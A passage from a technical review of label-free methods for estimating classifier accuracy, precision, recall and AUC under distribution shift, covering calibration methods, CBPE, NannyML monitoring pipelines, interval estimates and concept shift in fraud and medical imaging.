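| DomainNet, ATDOC | 8.2 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 23.5 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| DomainNet, BNM | 24.3 | 15.6 | 8.4 | 5.9 | 7.1 | 2.2 |

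PseudoCal had the lowest ECE of the label-free methods in four of the five rows. TransCal helped the networks that began with a high ECE, but it nearly tripled the ECE of ATDOC on DomainNet. A user without target labels could not have told whether TransCal had helped or hurt. The ordinary source temperature lowered the ECE in every row, so it was safer than either weighting method.

By the same limit as before, the average error of AC after PseudoCal would have been at most 1.9 to 11.1 points, depending on the row. That would make it competitive with the estimators designed for accuracy, but Hu and colleagues evaluate calibration, and they do so on different data from the comparisons of AC, ATC and COT.

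PseudoCal's weak point is confident errors. If a network confidently mistakes an unfamiliar breed of dog for a cat, it will probably also classify a blend that is mostly this dog as a cat, and PseudoCal will count that prediction as correct. Such errors occur on the unseen subclasses of BREEDS, where accuracy estimates based on confidence are at their worst. But Hu and colleagues report large improvements for a network with a target accuracy of only 30%, so a high error rate alone does not make the method fail.

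### Setting the temperature from an accuracy estimate

Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, reverses the usual order. Unsupervised Target Domain Calibration (UTDC) first estimates the target accuracy from the source accuracy and the difference between the two domains. It then chooses the temperature that makes mean confidence on the target equal to that estimate, $\hat A$:

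$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j\,\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{z_i}{T}\right) = \hat A.$$

As $T$ rises from zero, mean confidence falls steadily from 100% toward $1/K$ for $K$ classes, so exactly one temperature gives each value in between. If $T$ is chosen so that mean confidence equals the estimated accuracy $\hat A$, calibration in the large on the target depends entirely on whether $\hat A$ is right.

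Using AC after this step would be circular. The left side of the equation is AC on the scaled scores, so AC always returns the estimate used to set the temperature. In the ten-score example, that would be 50% with ATC's estimate and 67.7% with DoC's. This agreement is guaranteed, so it is no evidence for either figure. If the true accuracy is 70%, setting the temperature from ATC's estimate leaves AC 20 points too low and the ECE at 20% or more.

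Other label-free repairs avoid this circularity only to the extent that they use additional information. PAPE uses validation labels and a comparison of the inputs, and PseudoCal uses the network's behavior on blended images. UTDC gets all its information about accuracy from $\hat A$.

UTDC can still be useful for other purposes, because it turns one accuracy estimate for the whole target into a probability that each prediction is correct. A hospital could use these probabilities to decide which scans a doctor should review. Penso also compares several ways of estimating the target accuracy, by their error and by the calibration they lead to. Both comparisons test the estimate that goes into UTDC, which is the only accuracy estimate involved.

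Estimating accuracy separately for groups of predictions would give more information than one overall figure. *IW-GAE* (2023) uses importance weights to estimate each group's accuracy, then uses these estimates to calibrate confidence and choose between models.

### Calibrating during training

Someone who can still train the classifier can try to make its calibration survive the shift. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) starts from a condition that is both necessary and sufficient under covariate shift. With $C = 1$ for a right prediction and $S$ for the confidence, it requires that

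$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[P(C=1\mid X)\,\big|\,S=s\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\big[P(C=1\mid X)\,\big|\,S=s\big]$$

for every score $s$. Among the inputs with a given confidence, the average chance of being right has to be the same on source and target. If it is, a classifier with full calibration on the source also has it on the target, even when the inputs have changed a great deal. In the two-group example, the averages at 0.8 are 0.8 and 0.7, so the condition fails. If the classifier gave group A a confidence of 0.9 and group B a confidence of 0.6, the condition would hold for any mix of the two.

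The method sorts source and target inputs into bins by confidence, then adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss for differences between the two groups' average label probabilities in each bin. It uses no density ratios, so it cannot produce extreme weights. Estimating the penalty takes about as much data as estimating the ECE, and halving the tolerated error takes about four times as many examples.

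The true label probabilities are unknown, so the method estimates them with a second output layer, which is trained on source labels and then used on target inputs. If that layer were accurate on the target, a user could average its probability for each predicted class to get the target accuracy without further training. If it is wrong on the target in the same way as the classifier, the penalty can be zero while calibration is still poor. The method is meant to calibrate classifiers, not to estimate their accuracy. The experiments cover simulated and real covariate shifts.

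Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles are more general training methods that do not target a particular shift. Wang and colleagues found that Monte Carlo dropout had an ECE of 19.6% on Office-Home, worse than ordinary temperature scaling, and lowered accuracy from 68.3% to 66.7%. Hu and colleagues found that ensembles of ATDOC networks had an ECE of 8.8% on Office-Home, about twice that of a single network with PseudoCal, and 5.4% on DomainNet, nearly three times that of the single network.

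Another way to prepare for a new domain is to use labeled data from several others. Hu and colleagues distinguish methods that calibrate on multiple source domains from methods that alter the source validation set to imitate a range of targets. Both assume that the new target will resemble these real or artificial domains. A user with labeled data from five hospitals, for example, can check part of that assumption by calibrating on four, comparing AC with the true accuracy at the fifth, and repeating this with each hospital left out in turn. Unlike computing ECE alone, this tests the accuracy estimate directly.

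## Precision, recall, F1 and AUC without labels

Accuracy can be high even when a classifier is useless. If 3% of patients have a disease, a classifier that calls everyone healthy is right 97% of the time but finds nobody who is ill. Other metrics separate the two kinds of error. They start from the confusion matrix, which has four counts in a binary problem: true positives (TP, ill patients whom the classifier flags), false positives (FP, healthy patients whom it flags), false negatives (FN, ill patients whom it misses) and true negatives (TN, healthy patients whom it clears). Then

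$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

Precision is the share of flagged patients who are ill, and recall is the share of ill patients the classifier flags. F1 combines the two. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) recommends high recall where a missed case is dangerous, as in melanoma detection, and warns that F1 does not show which kind of error is more common. It also calls the choice of metric a central part of the accuracy requirement in the European Union's AI Act.

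### The expected confusion matrix

Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) fills in the confusion matrix from calibrated probabilities. Let $p$ be the probability that an input is positive. A positive prediction adds $p$ expected true positives and $1-p$ expected false positives. A negative prediction adds $p$ expected false negatives and $1-p$ expected true negatives. With five inputs and a cut-off of .5:

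| Probability $p$ | Prediction | TP | FP | FN | TN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .9 | Positive | .9 | .1 | | |
| .8 | Positive | .8 | .2 | | |
| .6 | Positive | .6 | .4 | | |
| .3 | Negative | | | .3 | .7 |
| .1 | Negative | | | .1 | .9 |
| Sum | | 2.3 | .7 | .4 | 1.6 |

The estimated accuracy is (2.3 + 1.6)/5 = .78, the same as AC. Precision is 2.3/3 = .77, recall is 2.3/2.7 = .85, and F1 is 4.6/5.7 = .81. For more than two classes, NannyML, a company that develops open-source monitoring software, treats each class in turn as positive and all others as negative, then averages the results (*Estimation of Performance of the Monitored Model*).

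The basic idea is older than CBPE. According to *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure maximizers* (2013), Lewis approximated expected F1 from independent label probabilities in 1995 to choose the predictions that would maximize it.

### From expected counts to expected metrics

Accuracy and precision are simple to estimate because their denominators are known. Accuracy is divided by the number of predictions, here five, and precision by the number of positive predictions, here three. The denominator of recall, the number of inputs that really are positive, is unknown, and the average of a ratio usually differs from the ratio of the averages. Suppose a batch has one true positive and, with equal probability, either no false negatives or three. Recall is then 1 or .25, which averages .63, but dividing the expected number of true positives by the expected number of positive inputs gives 1/2.5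 = .40.

Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, handle this by computing the whole distribution of each count. The number of true positives is a sum of independent yes-or-no events with different probabilities, so it follows what statisticians call a Poisson binomial distribution. In the example, it is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 0.8%, 11.6%, 44.4% and 43.2%. The number of false negatives is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of 63%, 34% and 3%. The algorithm goes through every pair of counts, computes the recall, and adds up the probabilities of pairs that give the same value:

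| Recall | 0 | .33 | .50 | .60 | .67 | .75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.8% | 0.3% | 5.3% | 1.3% | 15.1% | 14.7% | 62.5% |

The mean recall is .871, compared with .852 from the expected counts. For F1, the mean is .793, compared with .807. (Recall is undefined if no input is positive, and the team counts that case as zero.) The narrowest interval containing at least 95% of the probability for recall runs from .50 to 1, so five predictions are too few to estimate recall precisely.

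The difference between the two calculations quickly becomes negligible as the batch grows. In simulations, the shortcut's average error was already below 0.001 with 100 predictions. Kivimäki and colleagues recommend the full distribution for small batches and the shortcut for batches of about 500 or more, unless the user wants intervals.

They also checked the intervals on 10,000 simulated batches of each size, from 100 to 1,000 predictions. The 95% and 90% intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, or slightly more often. They drew the labels from the scores, so this test assumes that the scores are calibrated and the labels are independent. If a batch contains ten X-rays of the same patient, the errors tend to occur together and the intervals will usually be too narrow.

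### Estimating AUC

AUC has no single cut-off, so NannyML repeats the calculation with each distinct score as the cut-off. Each time, the expected counts give a true positive rate, TP/(TP + FN), and a false positive rate, FP/(FP + TN). AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the first rate against the second. In the example, a cut-off of .8 gives rates of 1.7/2.7 = .63 and .3/2.3 = .13. The area under the curve through all five points is about .84.

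*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that the true AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on their calibration. The label-free estimate does depend on calibration, because it uses the scores as probabilities. Suppose an overconfident classifier's logits are twice as large, so the five scores become .99, .94, .69, .16 and .01. The order and the true AUC stay the same, but the estimate rises from .84 to .94.

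Medical statisticians compute a similar quantity, the model-based concordance, from a model's coefficients and the characteristics of the patients. *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* explains that this figure is the same whether or not the coefficients are valid in the new population. It is the discrimination to expect if the coefficients are valid, and the paper uses observed outcomes to correct it when they are not. CBPE's estimate of AUC likewise assumes that the classifier's confidence scores are calibrated on the shifted data.

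### Why calibrated confidence is not enough

For accuracy, overconfidence in positive predictions can cancel underconfidence in negative ones. Precision and recall do not allow this. Suppose a classifier makes 200 positive and 800 negative predictions, all with a confidence of 90%. In truth, 60% of the positive predictions and 97.5% of the negative ones are right:

| | Estimated | True |
|---|---|---|
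| TP, FP | 180, 20 | 120, 80 |
| FN, TN | 80, 720 | 20, 780 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 90% | 60% |
| Recall | 69% | 86% |
| F1 | .78 | .71 |

Every score is 90% and 90% of the predictions are right overall, so the confidence is calibrated in the large and also fully calibrated. AC estimates the accuracy exactly, but the precision estimate is 30 points too high.

CBPE's expected counts are correct if the mean of $p$ equals the share of positives within each predicted class. In a binary problem, it is enough to check on labeled data that mean confidence equals accuracy and that the mean of $p$ equals the overall share of positives. Let $a$ be the error in the estimated TP and $b$ the error in the estimated FN. The first condition requires $a = b$ and the second requires $a = -b$, so both errors must be zero. The classifier in the table fails the second check, because its probabilities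 imply 260 positives when there are only 140.

Kivimäki and colleagues prove that full calibration of $p$ on the target is sufficient, provided that the classifier always makes the same prediction for the same score. The standard deviation of the precision estimate is then at most $1/(2\sqrt{n_+})$, where $n_+$ is the number of positive predictions. With 25 positive predictions, this limit is 10 percentage points, regardless of how many negative predictions the batch contains.

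NannyML calibrates $p$ with isotonic regression on labeled reference data, and keeps the result only if it lowers the average ECE on held-out parts of those data. This addresses miscalibration on the source, but $p$ can still be miscalibrated on the target, which PAPE tries to correct under covariate shift.

### Tests on tabular data

Kivimäki and colleagues tested CBPE on eight datasets from the TableShift benchmark, with an XGBoost classifier for each and 1,000 random batches of 500 predictions. The table shows the errors on shifted data, in points, for five of the datasets. The paper labels these figures mean absolute errors, but a companion table with the same label contains negative values, so the figures appear to be averages of signed errors, in which overestimates and underestimates offset each other.

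| Data | Calibration error, source → target | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.1% → 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Food stamps | 0.5% → 2.0% | 1.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Income | 0.6% → 5.7% | 1.7 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 0.3 |
| Hypertension | 1.2% → 14.8% | 6.2 | 11.4 | 6.4 | 0.1 |
| ASSISTments (online tutoring) | 0.3% → 31.9% | 31.6 | 37.5 | 0.1 | 26.2 |

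Before the shift, the average errors were at most 2 points on all eight datasets. After the shift, the errors in estimated accuracy and precision had a strong positive correlation with the calibration error, though much of that correlation comes from ASSISTments.

Some of the estimates were accurate only by luck. For hypertension, the F1 estimate was almost perfect, but the precision and recall estimates were well off. The published figures are consistent with offsetting errors, with precision estimated too low and recall too high. This happens when positives become more common than the classifier's probabilities imply, and here their share rose from 40% to 58%. On ASSISTments, the recall estimate was right despite terrible calibration, because the classifier called about 85% of the inputs positive and so could miss very few positives. A correct F1 or recall estimate is therefore weak evidence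 that the other estimates are correct.

Estimates for individual batches can also be far off when positives are rare. Only 5% of the people in the shifted unemployment data were positive, or about 26 in a batch of 500. The average errors were below 1 point, but two standard deviations came to 12 points for precision and 15 for recall and F1.

CBPE did better on a simulated covariate shift than on the harder TableShift cases. The team placed points around a sphere in 2 to 1,000 dimensions and raised the share of hard points from 20% to 80%. Classifier accuracy fell by 7 to 16 points. With ten or more features, CBPE's average errors stayed below 2 points for every metric, but with two features the average error for precision reached 5 points.

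### Finding quasars

*Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (Humphrey, Kuberski and colleagues, 2022) used CBPE to estimate F1 three years before the paper with the proofs appeared. Most of the team worked at NannyML. Their classifiers used only brightness and color to pick out quasars, the very bright centers of distant galaxies, from 351,089 stars, galaxies and quasars in the Sloan Digital Sky Survey.

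They trained three kinds of tree-based classifier on a small sample from one strip of sky and calibrated them with isotonic regression. F1 was about .8 over most of the sky but fell to about .2 in two regions where the Milky Way adds many stars. The CBPE estimates followed both drops. $R^2$ was .92 for the random forest, .76 for XGBoost and .74 for LightGBM. This $R^2$ compares the estimates directly with the true values, without fitting a line first, so a constant bias would lower it.

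The average relative error was 11% to 12%. When the true F1 is .8, an error of that size is almost .1, so the method is better at finding regions where a classifier fails than at measuring small differences. In preliminary tests on other data, Humphrey and colleagues found that CBPE was less accurate under concept shift.

### Rare findings on chest X-rays

These metrics are much harder to estimate for neural networks on medical images. In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect three conditions in three large collections of chest X-rays, then tested each network on all three collections.

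On new images from the same collection, CBPE's accuracy estimates were off by 2.4 points, but its precision estimates were off by 47. This can easily happen when positive predictions are rare. If 5% of predictions are positive and CBPE overestimates their precision by 47 points, that error raises its accuracy estimate by only about 2.4 points.

Flühmann and colleagues used uncalibrated scores in the main comparison because temperature scaling had brought no consistent improvement. Scaling might not help with a cut-off of .5 because it never moves a binary probability across .5. The estimated precision is therefore at least 50% at any temperature, even if the true precision is 10%. Isotonic regression does not have this limit, but they did not report testing it.

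Both ATC and DoC have been extended to estimate the confusion matrix. The ATC version, CM-ATC, uses separate thresholds for positive and negative predictions, an idea from Li and colleagues' class-specific ATC. In each group, the fraction of target scores above the threshold estimates the share of predictions that are correct. Multiplying that fraction by the number of predictions in the group estimates the true positives or true negatives, and the remaining predictions are counted as false positives or false negatives.

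If 70% of 200 positive target predictions and 95% of 800 negative ones are above their thresholds, the matrix has 140 true positives and 40 false negatives, so recall is 78%. CM-DoC instead adds the change in mean confidence to the validation figure, separately for each group. For comparison, the team also used plain ATC and DoC with the desired metric in place of accuracy. These are the MAEs on the other two collections, in points:

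| Metric | CBPE | ATC | CM-ATC | DoC | CM-DoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.4 | 6.4 | 2.8 | 6.8 | 3.6 |
| Precision | 47.6 | 23.6 | 14.8 | 19.2 | 15.5 |
| Recall | 12.4 | 16.0 | 10.5 | 14.6 | 18.8 |
| F1 | 31.4 | 25.4 | 14.0 | 20.1 | 14.6 |
| AUC | 7.9 | 5.2 | 7.4 | 6.4 | 12.2 |

CM-ATC was best on every metric in the table except AUC, where plain ATC did better. Its errors of 14 to 15 points for precision and F1 are still too large for making decisions about patients. All four versions of ATC and DoC had errors of 4 points or less on the original collection, mostly because they are designed to reproduce the validation figures when the data hasn't shifted.

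The team then created a covariate shift by adding white bars to the images. In training, the bars usually appeared on X-rays with the disease, so the network learned to rely on them. When they made the bars misleading more often, all the performance estimates fell, but by less than the actual performance did.

MOVAL, a method by Li and colleagues, fits separate parameters for each class and metric. In classification, it lowered the average error of F1 estimates from 21.3 to 14.0 points and that of precision estimates from 31.2 to 27.0. In segmentation, a network labels every pixel of a scan, and accuracy is often close to 100% because most pixels are background. On these tasks, MOVAL lowered the average error of F1 estimates from 12.9 to 4.7 points for two-dimensional images and from 15.4 to 4.7 for three-dimensional ones. Li and colleagues advise users to confirm precision estimates with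 a modest labeled sample when positives are very rare or their share may have changed.

### When the share of positives changes

Flühmann and colleagues also varied the share of X-rays with fluid around the lungs from its original 38% to values between 5% and 95%. All the estimators performed poorly. True recall and AUC stayed constant, and plain ATC and DoC estimated them best. The methods based on the confusion matrix did better on precision and F1, which change with that share, but still had large errors.

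In the example with cloudy and clear X-rays, the share of pneumonia falls from 50% to 10%. With probabilities calibrated on the source, CBPE estimates a precision of 75% and a recall of 77%, but the true values are 25% and 90%. CM-ATC would not help, for the same reason that MOVAL's separate parameters did not.

Correcting the probabilities for the new class proportions before filling in the matrix gives the right precision and recall here, as it did for accuracy. This works only because the shift is a pure label shift. Since the errors depend so much on the type of shift, Flühmann and colleagues recommend accompanying any performance estimate with methods that detect a shift and identify its type.

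## Running the estimate on live data

A bank that predicts loan defaults learns months later whether a prediction was right, and it never finds out for applicants it rejected. Labels are also slow to arrive for fraud, which may come to light only after an investigation or a customer's complaint, and for lost subscribers, whom a service can recognize only after a period of inactivity (*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*). Solozobov (2026) adds in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* that labels in clinical settings can lag by months or years.

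While they wait, engineers commonly watch the inputs. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 136 publications on monitoring and explain that changes in the inputs or predictions serve as stand-ins for performance because labels are often missing. In finance, the most common measure is the population stability index (PSI). With $r_b$ and $q_b$ for the shares of category $b$ in the old and new data,

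$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_b (q_b - r_b)\,\ln\frac{q_b}{r_b}.$$

According to Solozobov, a PSI above 0.2 typically counts as a significant shift.

Such an alarm can't tell a harmful shift from a harmless one. Suppose the share of loan applicants under 30 grows from 20% to 45%, which gives a PSI of 0.30. The effect on accuracy depends on how well the classifier does in each age group:

| Accuracy, under 30 | Accuracy, 30 and over | Overall, before → after |
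|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% → 90% |
| 95% | 85% | 87% → 89.5% |
| 85% | 95% | 93% → 90.5% |

The alarm goes off in all three cases, although only the last calls for action. Kivimäki and colleagues warn that teams who treat every shift as a loss of performance may pay for retraining they don't need. The size of the shift is also a poor guide to its effect on performance. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* points out that a failed database join that empties a whole group of columns may barely affect performance, while a slight delay in updating one feature can seriously reduce it. Białek and colleagues developed PAPE, their estimator for covariate shift, for the same reason. An accuracy estimate at least measures the quantity the user cares about.

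### A monitoring pipeline

The open-source library NannyML, now at version 0.13.1, shows how the parts fit together:

1. Choose a reference period, for which labels are available and the classifier worked acceptably.
2. Calibrate the classifier's probabilities on the reference data.
3. Divide the reference data and the new data into batches, by date or by number of predictions.
4. Estimate the chosen metric for each new batch with CBPE.
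5. Put a band around each estimate to show how far chance could move the true value.
6. Raise an alert if the estimate falls outside limits set on the reference batches.
7. When labels arrive, compute the true metric and compare.

The reference data must not include training data. Classifiers tend to overfit their training data, so limits computed from it would reflect a performance that the classifier cannot repeat, as NannyML's *Data requirements* warns. Calibration on training data would also be biased.

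The band, which is easy to confuse with the limits, shows how far one batch's true metric might be from the estimate. The limits are for judging change over time. According to NannyML's *Thresholds*, they lie by default three standard deviations above and below the metric's average over the reference batches. NannyML's *Chunking Considerations* calls six reference batches a reasonable minimum, though far from optimal. With only six, the measured standard deviation can easily be a third too high or too low, which makes the limits too wide or too narrow by the same proportion.

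NannyML's *Comparing Estimated and Realized Performance* works through an example with a classifier that predicts whether customers will repay a car loan. Each batch has 5,000 predictions and covers about a month. The limits for AUC are .9633 and .9787.

| | First five batches | Last five batches |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated AUC | .9707 to .9714 | .9611 to .9625 |
| True AUC | .9677 to .9763 | .9576 to .9631 |
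| Alerts from the estimate | None | All five |
| Alerts from the labels | None | All five |

On average, the estimate fell by .0095 and the true AUC by .0114, so the estimate missed about a sixth of the drop. All ten true values lie inside their bands. But the data are synthetic and were made for a tutorial, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would work in a bank.

The example also shows that the default limits can be too wide for the estimates. The estimates in the first five batches differ by less than .001, but the true values differ by almost .009 because the true AUC of a batch also depends on chance in the labels. The same limits apply to both, so a lasting drop in the estimates from .971 to .966 would be obvious on a chart but would never trigger an alert.

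The choice of metric also matters. In the same data, estimated F1 fell from about .94 to .91, well below its lower limit of .935, while estimated AUC only just crossed its own. Limits based on past variation identify unusual batches, but the classifier may still perform well enough on those batches, or may have performed too poorly all along. Users can instead set fixed limits, such as the lowest F1 a lender will accept.

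### The uncertainty of one batch

Suppose that the scores are calibrated on the new data and that the predictions are right or wrong independently of each other. Each prediction then resembles the toss of a coin that comes up "right" with probability $s_i$. The number of right predictions, $K$, follows a Poisson binomial distribution, the same kind that CBPE uses for true positives. The variances of independent tosses add up, so

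$$\mathbb{E}[K] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(K) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(1-s_i).$$

For the ten target scores in the running example, the sum of $s_i(1-s_i)$ is 1.71. The standard deviation is the square root, about 1.3 right predictions out of ten, or 13 percentage points. The whole distribution is:

| Right predictions | 4 or fewer | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
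| Probability | 2.1% | 7.3% | 18.4% | 28.7% | 26.9% | 13.8% | 3.0% |

AC estimates an accuracy of 72.4%, but the 95% interval runs from 50% to 100%. With 500 predictions that have the same mix of scores, the standard deviation is 1.8 points and the interval narrows to about 69% to 76%. A batch of that size has too many combinations of right and wrong predictions to list, so Kivimäki and colleagues use an algorithm based on the Fourier transform that gives the exact distribution almost instantly.

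The same ten scores earlier gave AC a standard error of 5.7 points. That standard error measures how much mean confidence would vary across samples of ten inputs, and it matters when estimating accuracy on the whole target distribution. The 13 points measure the uncertainty about how many of these ten predictions are right.

The two are connected. With $\mu$ for the mean score,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(1-s_i) = \mu(1-\mu) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\mu)^2.$$

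The term $\mu(1-\mu)$ would be the variance if every prediction had the same chance of being right. Using the individual scores reduces it by the variance of the scores. A classifier that separates easy inputs from hard ones therefore gets a narrower interval than one that gives every input the same score.

NannyML's *Calculating Sampling Error* describes a simpler band that doesn't use this information. The band extends three standard errors each way, where the standard error is the standard deviation of right and wrong predictions in the reference data divided by the square root of the batch size. The new batch affects the band's width only through its size. In the car-loan example, the standard error of AUC is .0018 in every batch, before and after the drop. NannyML acknowledges that batches taken in order of time are often not independent samples, but considers the result precise enough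 given how little computation it takes.

Kivimäki and colleagues tested both kinds of interval on their simulated classifier, which is calibrated by construction. They narrowed the standard-error band to 1.96 standard errors so that both intervals had a 95% target. They then counted how often each interval contained the batch's true accuracy in 10,000 trials, using batches of 100 to 500 predictions with and without a shift. The Poisson binomial intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The standard-error bands contained it much more often than that because they were too wide. The published settings imply that they were about 28% too wide before the shift because they ignore the variance of the scores, as can be seen from the formula above.

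A band that is too wide can hide a real drop in accuracy. Two of the four researchers worked at NannyML, and the team planned to add the better intervals to the library. The documentation still describes the standard-error band.

### Bias does not shrink with batch size

The coverage test used calibrated scores, and with real data nobody can be sure of that. Suppose every score is 5 points higher than the true chance of being right, and the scores are otherwise the same mix as before. A larger batch then makes the interval worse:

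| Batch size | Standard deviation | 95% interval | How often it contains the true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.1 points | ± 8.1 points | 76% |
| 500 | 1.8 points | ± 3.6 points | 24% |
| 2,000 | 0.9 points | ± 1.8 points | Less than 0.1% |

The interval narrows around the wrong value. A bias of 5 points is not extreme. On shifted tabular data from the TableShift benchmark, CBPE's average error for accuracy was 6 points on the hypertension data and 32 points on the online tutoring data.

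Small batches give noisy results. A simulation by NannyML shows that a classifier that is right half the time can score 60% on 100 predictions by chance. Some metrics are also undefined if a batch contains no positive cases. Larger batches reduce these problems but delay detection. A clinic that makes 20 predictions a day needs 25 working days to fill a batch of 500, and a classifier that fails on the first day will look normal until then.

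Kivimäki and colleagues propose, as a minimum standard, that an estimator's average error be smaller than the change in accuracy it is supposed to detect. In their experiment with a straight boundary, AC only just met this standard for a random forest, whose accuracy fell by 3.8 points under the strongest shift while AC's average error was 2.9 points even after recalibration. AC met it easily for XGBoost, with a fall of 3.1 points and an error of 1.1.

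### When the labels change and the inputs do not

The most serious bias comes from concept shift. Suppose a fraud detector passes 10,000 payments with 99% confidence each, and about 100 of them are fraudulent, as expected. Criminals then learn to imitate ordinary purchases, matching their amounts and shops. The next 10,000 payments look just like the last, but 500 of them are fraudulent. Accuracy has fallen to 95%, while AC still gives 99%, with an interval of ± 0.2 points.

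Solozobov simulated this with about 590,000 real transactions, adding artificial shifts and delaying the labels by 30 to 180 days. A combination of label-free indicators detected covariate shift, and mixtures of shifts, in every monitoring window. It never detected concept shift when the inputs stayed the same, and no combination of such indicators could, because anything computed from the inputs also stays the same. Solozobov also notes that CBPE typically overestimates performance under concept shift.

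Solozobov's own proposal rates the evidence behind a decision rather than the classifier's accuracy. Its score combines how complete, fresh, reliable and representative that evidence is, and falls while the labels are pending, even when nothing has shifted. A risk committee could use the falling score as a reminder that its last real measurement is four months old. However, Solozobov has not tested which score should lead to which action.

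### A small budget for labels

Detecting concept shift requires labels, though not many. If a doctor reviews a random sample of $m$ predictions and the accuracy is $a$, the standard error of the measured accuracy is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/m}$. At an accuracy of 80%, 100 labels give a standard error of 4 points and 400 give 2. The measurement is unbiased under every kind of shift and needs no calibration. A confidence-based estimate can cover the periods between such samples.

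Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*, try to get more from each label. Their method suits shifts that happen gradually:

1. Match each new batch to the previous one by optimal transport, so that similar inputs form pairs.
2. Follow the matches back, batch by batch, to the original labeled data.
3. Treat the labels found there as probabilities for the new input, and estimate accuracy from them.
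4. For each input, compute the standard deviation of "right or wrong" under these probabilities, and average over the batch.
5. If the average exceeds 0.1, request labels for the inputs with the largest standard deviations.

If the matches from one picture lead back to cats 70% of the time and to dogs 30%, the prediction "cat" has a 70% chance of being right. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3} = 0.46$, so this picture would be among the first to get a new label.

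Copying labels in a single jump, as Decker and colleagues did in earlier work, fails when inputs have moved a long way, but copying them in small steps can follow the movement. The team proves that the error is at most a sum with one term per step, where each term depends on how far the inputs moved and how quickly labels change between neighboring inputs. The guarantee therefore weakens the longer the method runs without new labels.

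In one test, the points of two classes form interlocking crescents, which the team rotated by 2 degrees at each of 100 steps. Each class gradually moves to where the other used to be, so the right label for a given position changes. The table gives MAE in points for neural networks on this and three other tests:

| Gradual shift | AC | ATC | One jump | Small steps | Small steps with new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
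| Crescents, rotated | 35.3 | 36.8 | 23.2 | 10.2 | 2.3 |
| Clusters, rotated | 44.0 | 43.5 | 46.7 | 30.4 | 3.3 |
| Handwritten digits, rotated | 49.3 | 48.4 | 21.9 | 9.9 | 7.2 |
| Photographs, seven distortions | 9.5 | 6.6 | 13.5 | 5.4 | 4.9 |

Confidence is almost useless for estimating accuracy in the first three tests because the classifier stays confident in predictions that have become wrong. This happens less on distorted photographs, where ATC does nearly as well as the small steps. The results on the clusters show that the label-free version can also fail badly.

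Choosing the most uncertain inputs also saves labels. On the crescents, the method needed 10 label requests, compared with 23 under random selection, and the estimates were about as accurate. Each request covers half a batch, so 10 requests in 100 steps amount to 5% of all inputs. Labeling that share is manageable for photographs of cats but could be a lot of work for radiologists.

The method still depends on the inputs, so if fraud changes while payments look the same, it matches each payment to similar old ones and copies their outdated labels. The calculated uncertainty stays as low as before, so the change doesn't trigger requests for new labels. Labeling a few randomly chosen payments in each batch is a sensible safeguard, since the choice doesn't depend on the calculated uncertainty. Users should keep these labels separate from the ones the method requests, which come from the hardest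 inputs and would make the measured accuracy too low.

### Unfamiliar inputs and faulty data

Input checks are more useful alongside the estimate than in place of it. NannyML gives the example of a classifier trained only on young people and applied to middle-aged ones. A random forest gives the middle-aged people the probabilities it learned for the oldest people in its training data. Logistic regression extends the trend it found with age, which is right only if the true trend continues in a straight line. In both cases the scores look normal, and so does the estimate CBPE computes from them.

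A check for unfamiliar values would flag the new ages at once. The NannyML library includes one check for categories absent from the reference data and another for unusual combinations of features. The second learns to compress the reference inputs into fewer numbers and then reconstruct them. If a new batch has larger reconstruction errors than usual, its features no longer vary together as they did in the reference data. For images, Roschewitz and Glocker's distance check serves a similar purpose. When such a check flags a batch, the accuracy estimate for that batch is less reliable, whether it is high or low.

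Faults in the data are harder to handle because they can look like ordinary changes in the population, as the database fault at the music service did. The classifier there has learned that inactive users tend to leave, so it confidently predicts that the affected users will leave, although most are listening as usual. The fault acts as a concept shift because the same recorded features now go with a different outcome, even though users' behavior hasn't changed.

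*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* starts from records of the data pipeline, which can show that a join failed or a table was out of date. Engineers reproduce these faults in labeled data and reweight the data to match the current population. They can then remove one fault at a time and rerun the classifier to see how much each repair would help and which to make first.

The approach works only for faults that are detectable in the records. It doesn't use the classifier's confidence, so it can be used to check a confidence-based estimate. But because it reweights old labels, it can't detect that people with the same true features have begun to behave differently, so it would also fail in the fraud example.

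### Estimates compared with later labels

Most tests of these methods hide existing labels from the estimator. The most realistic tests follow data through time, as the census test of PAPE did over two years.

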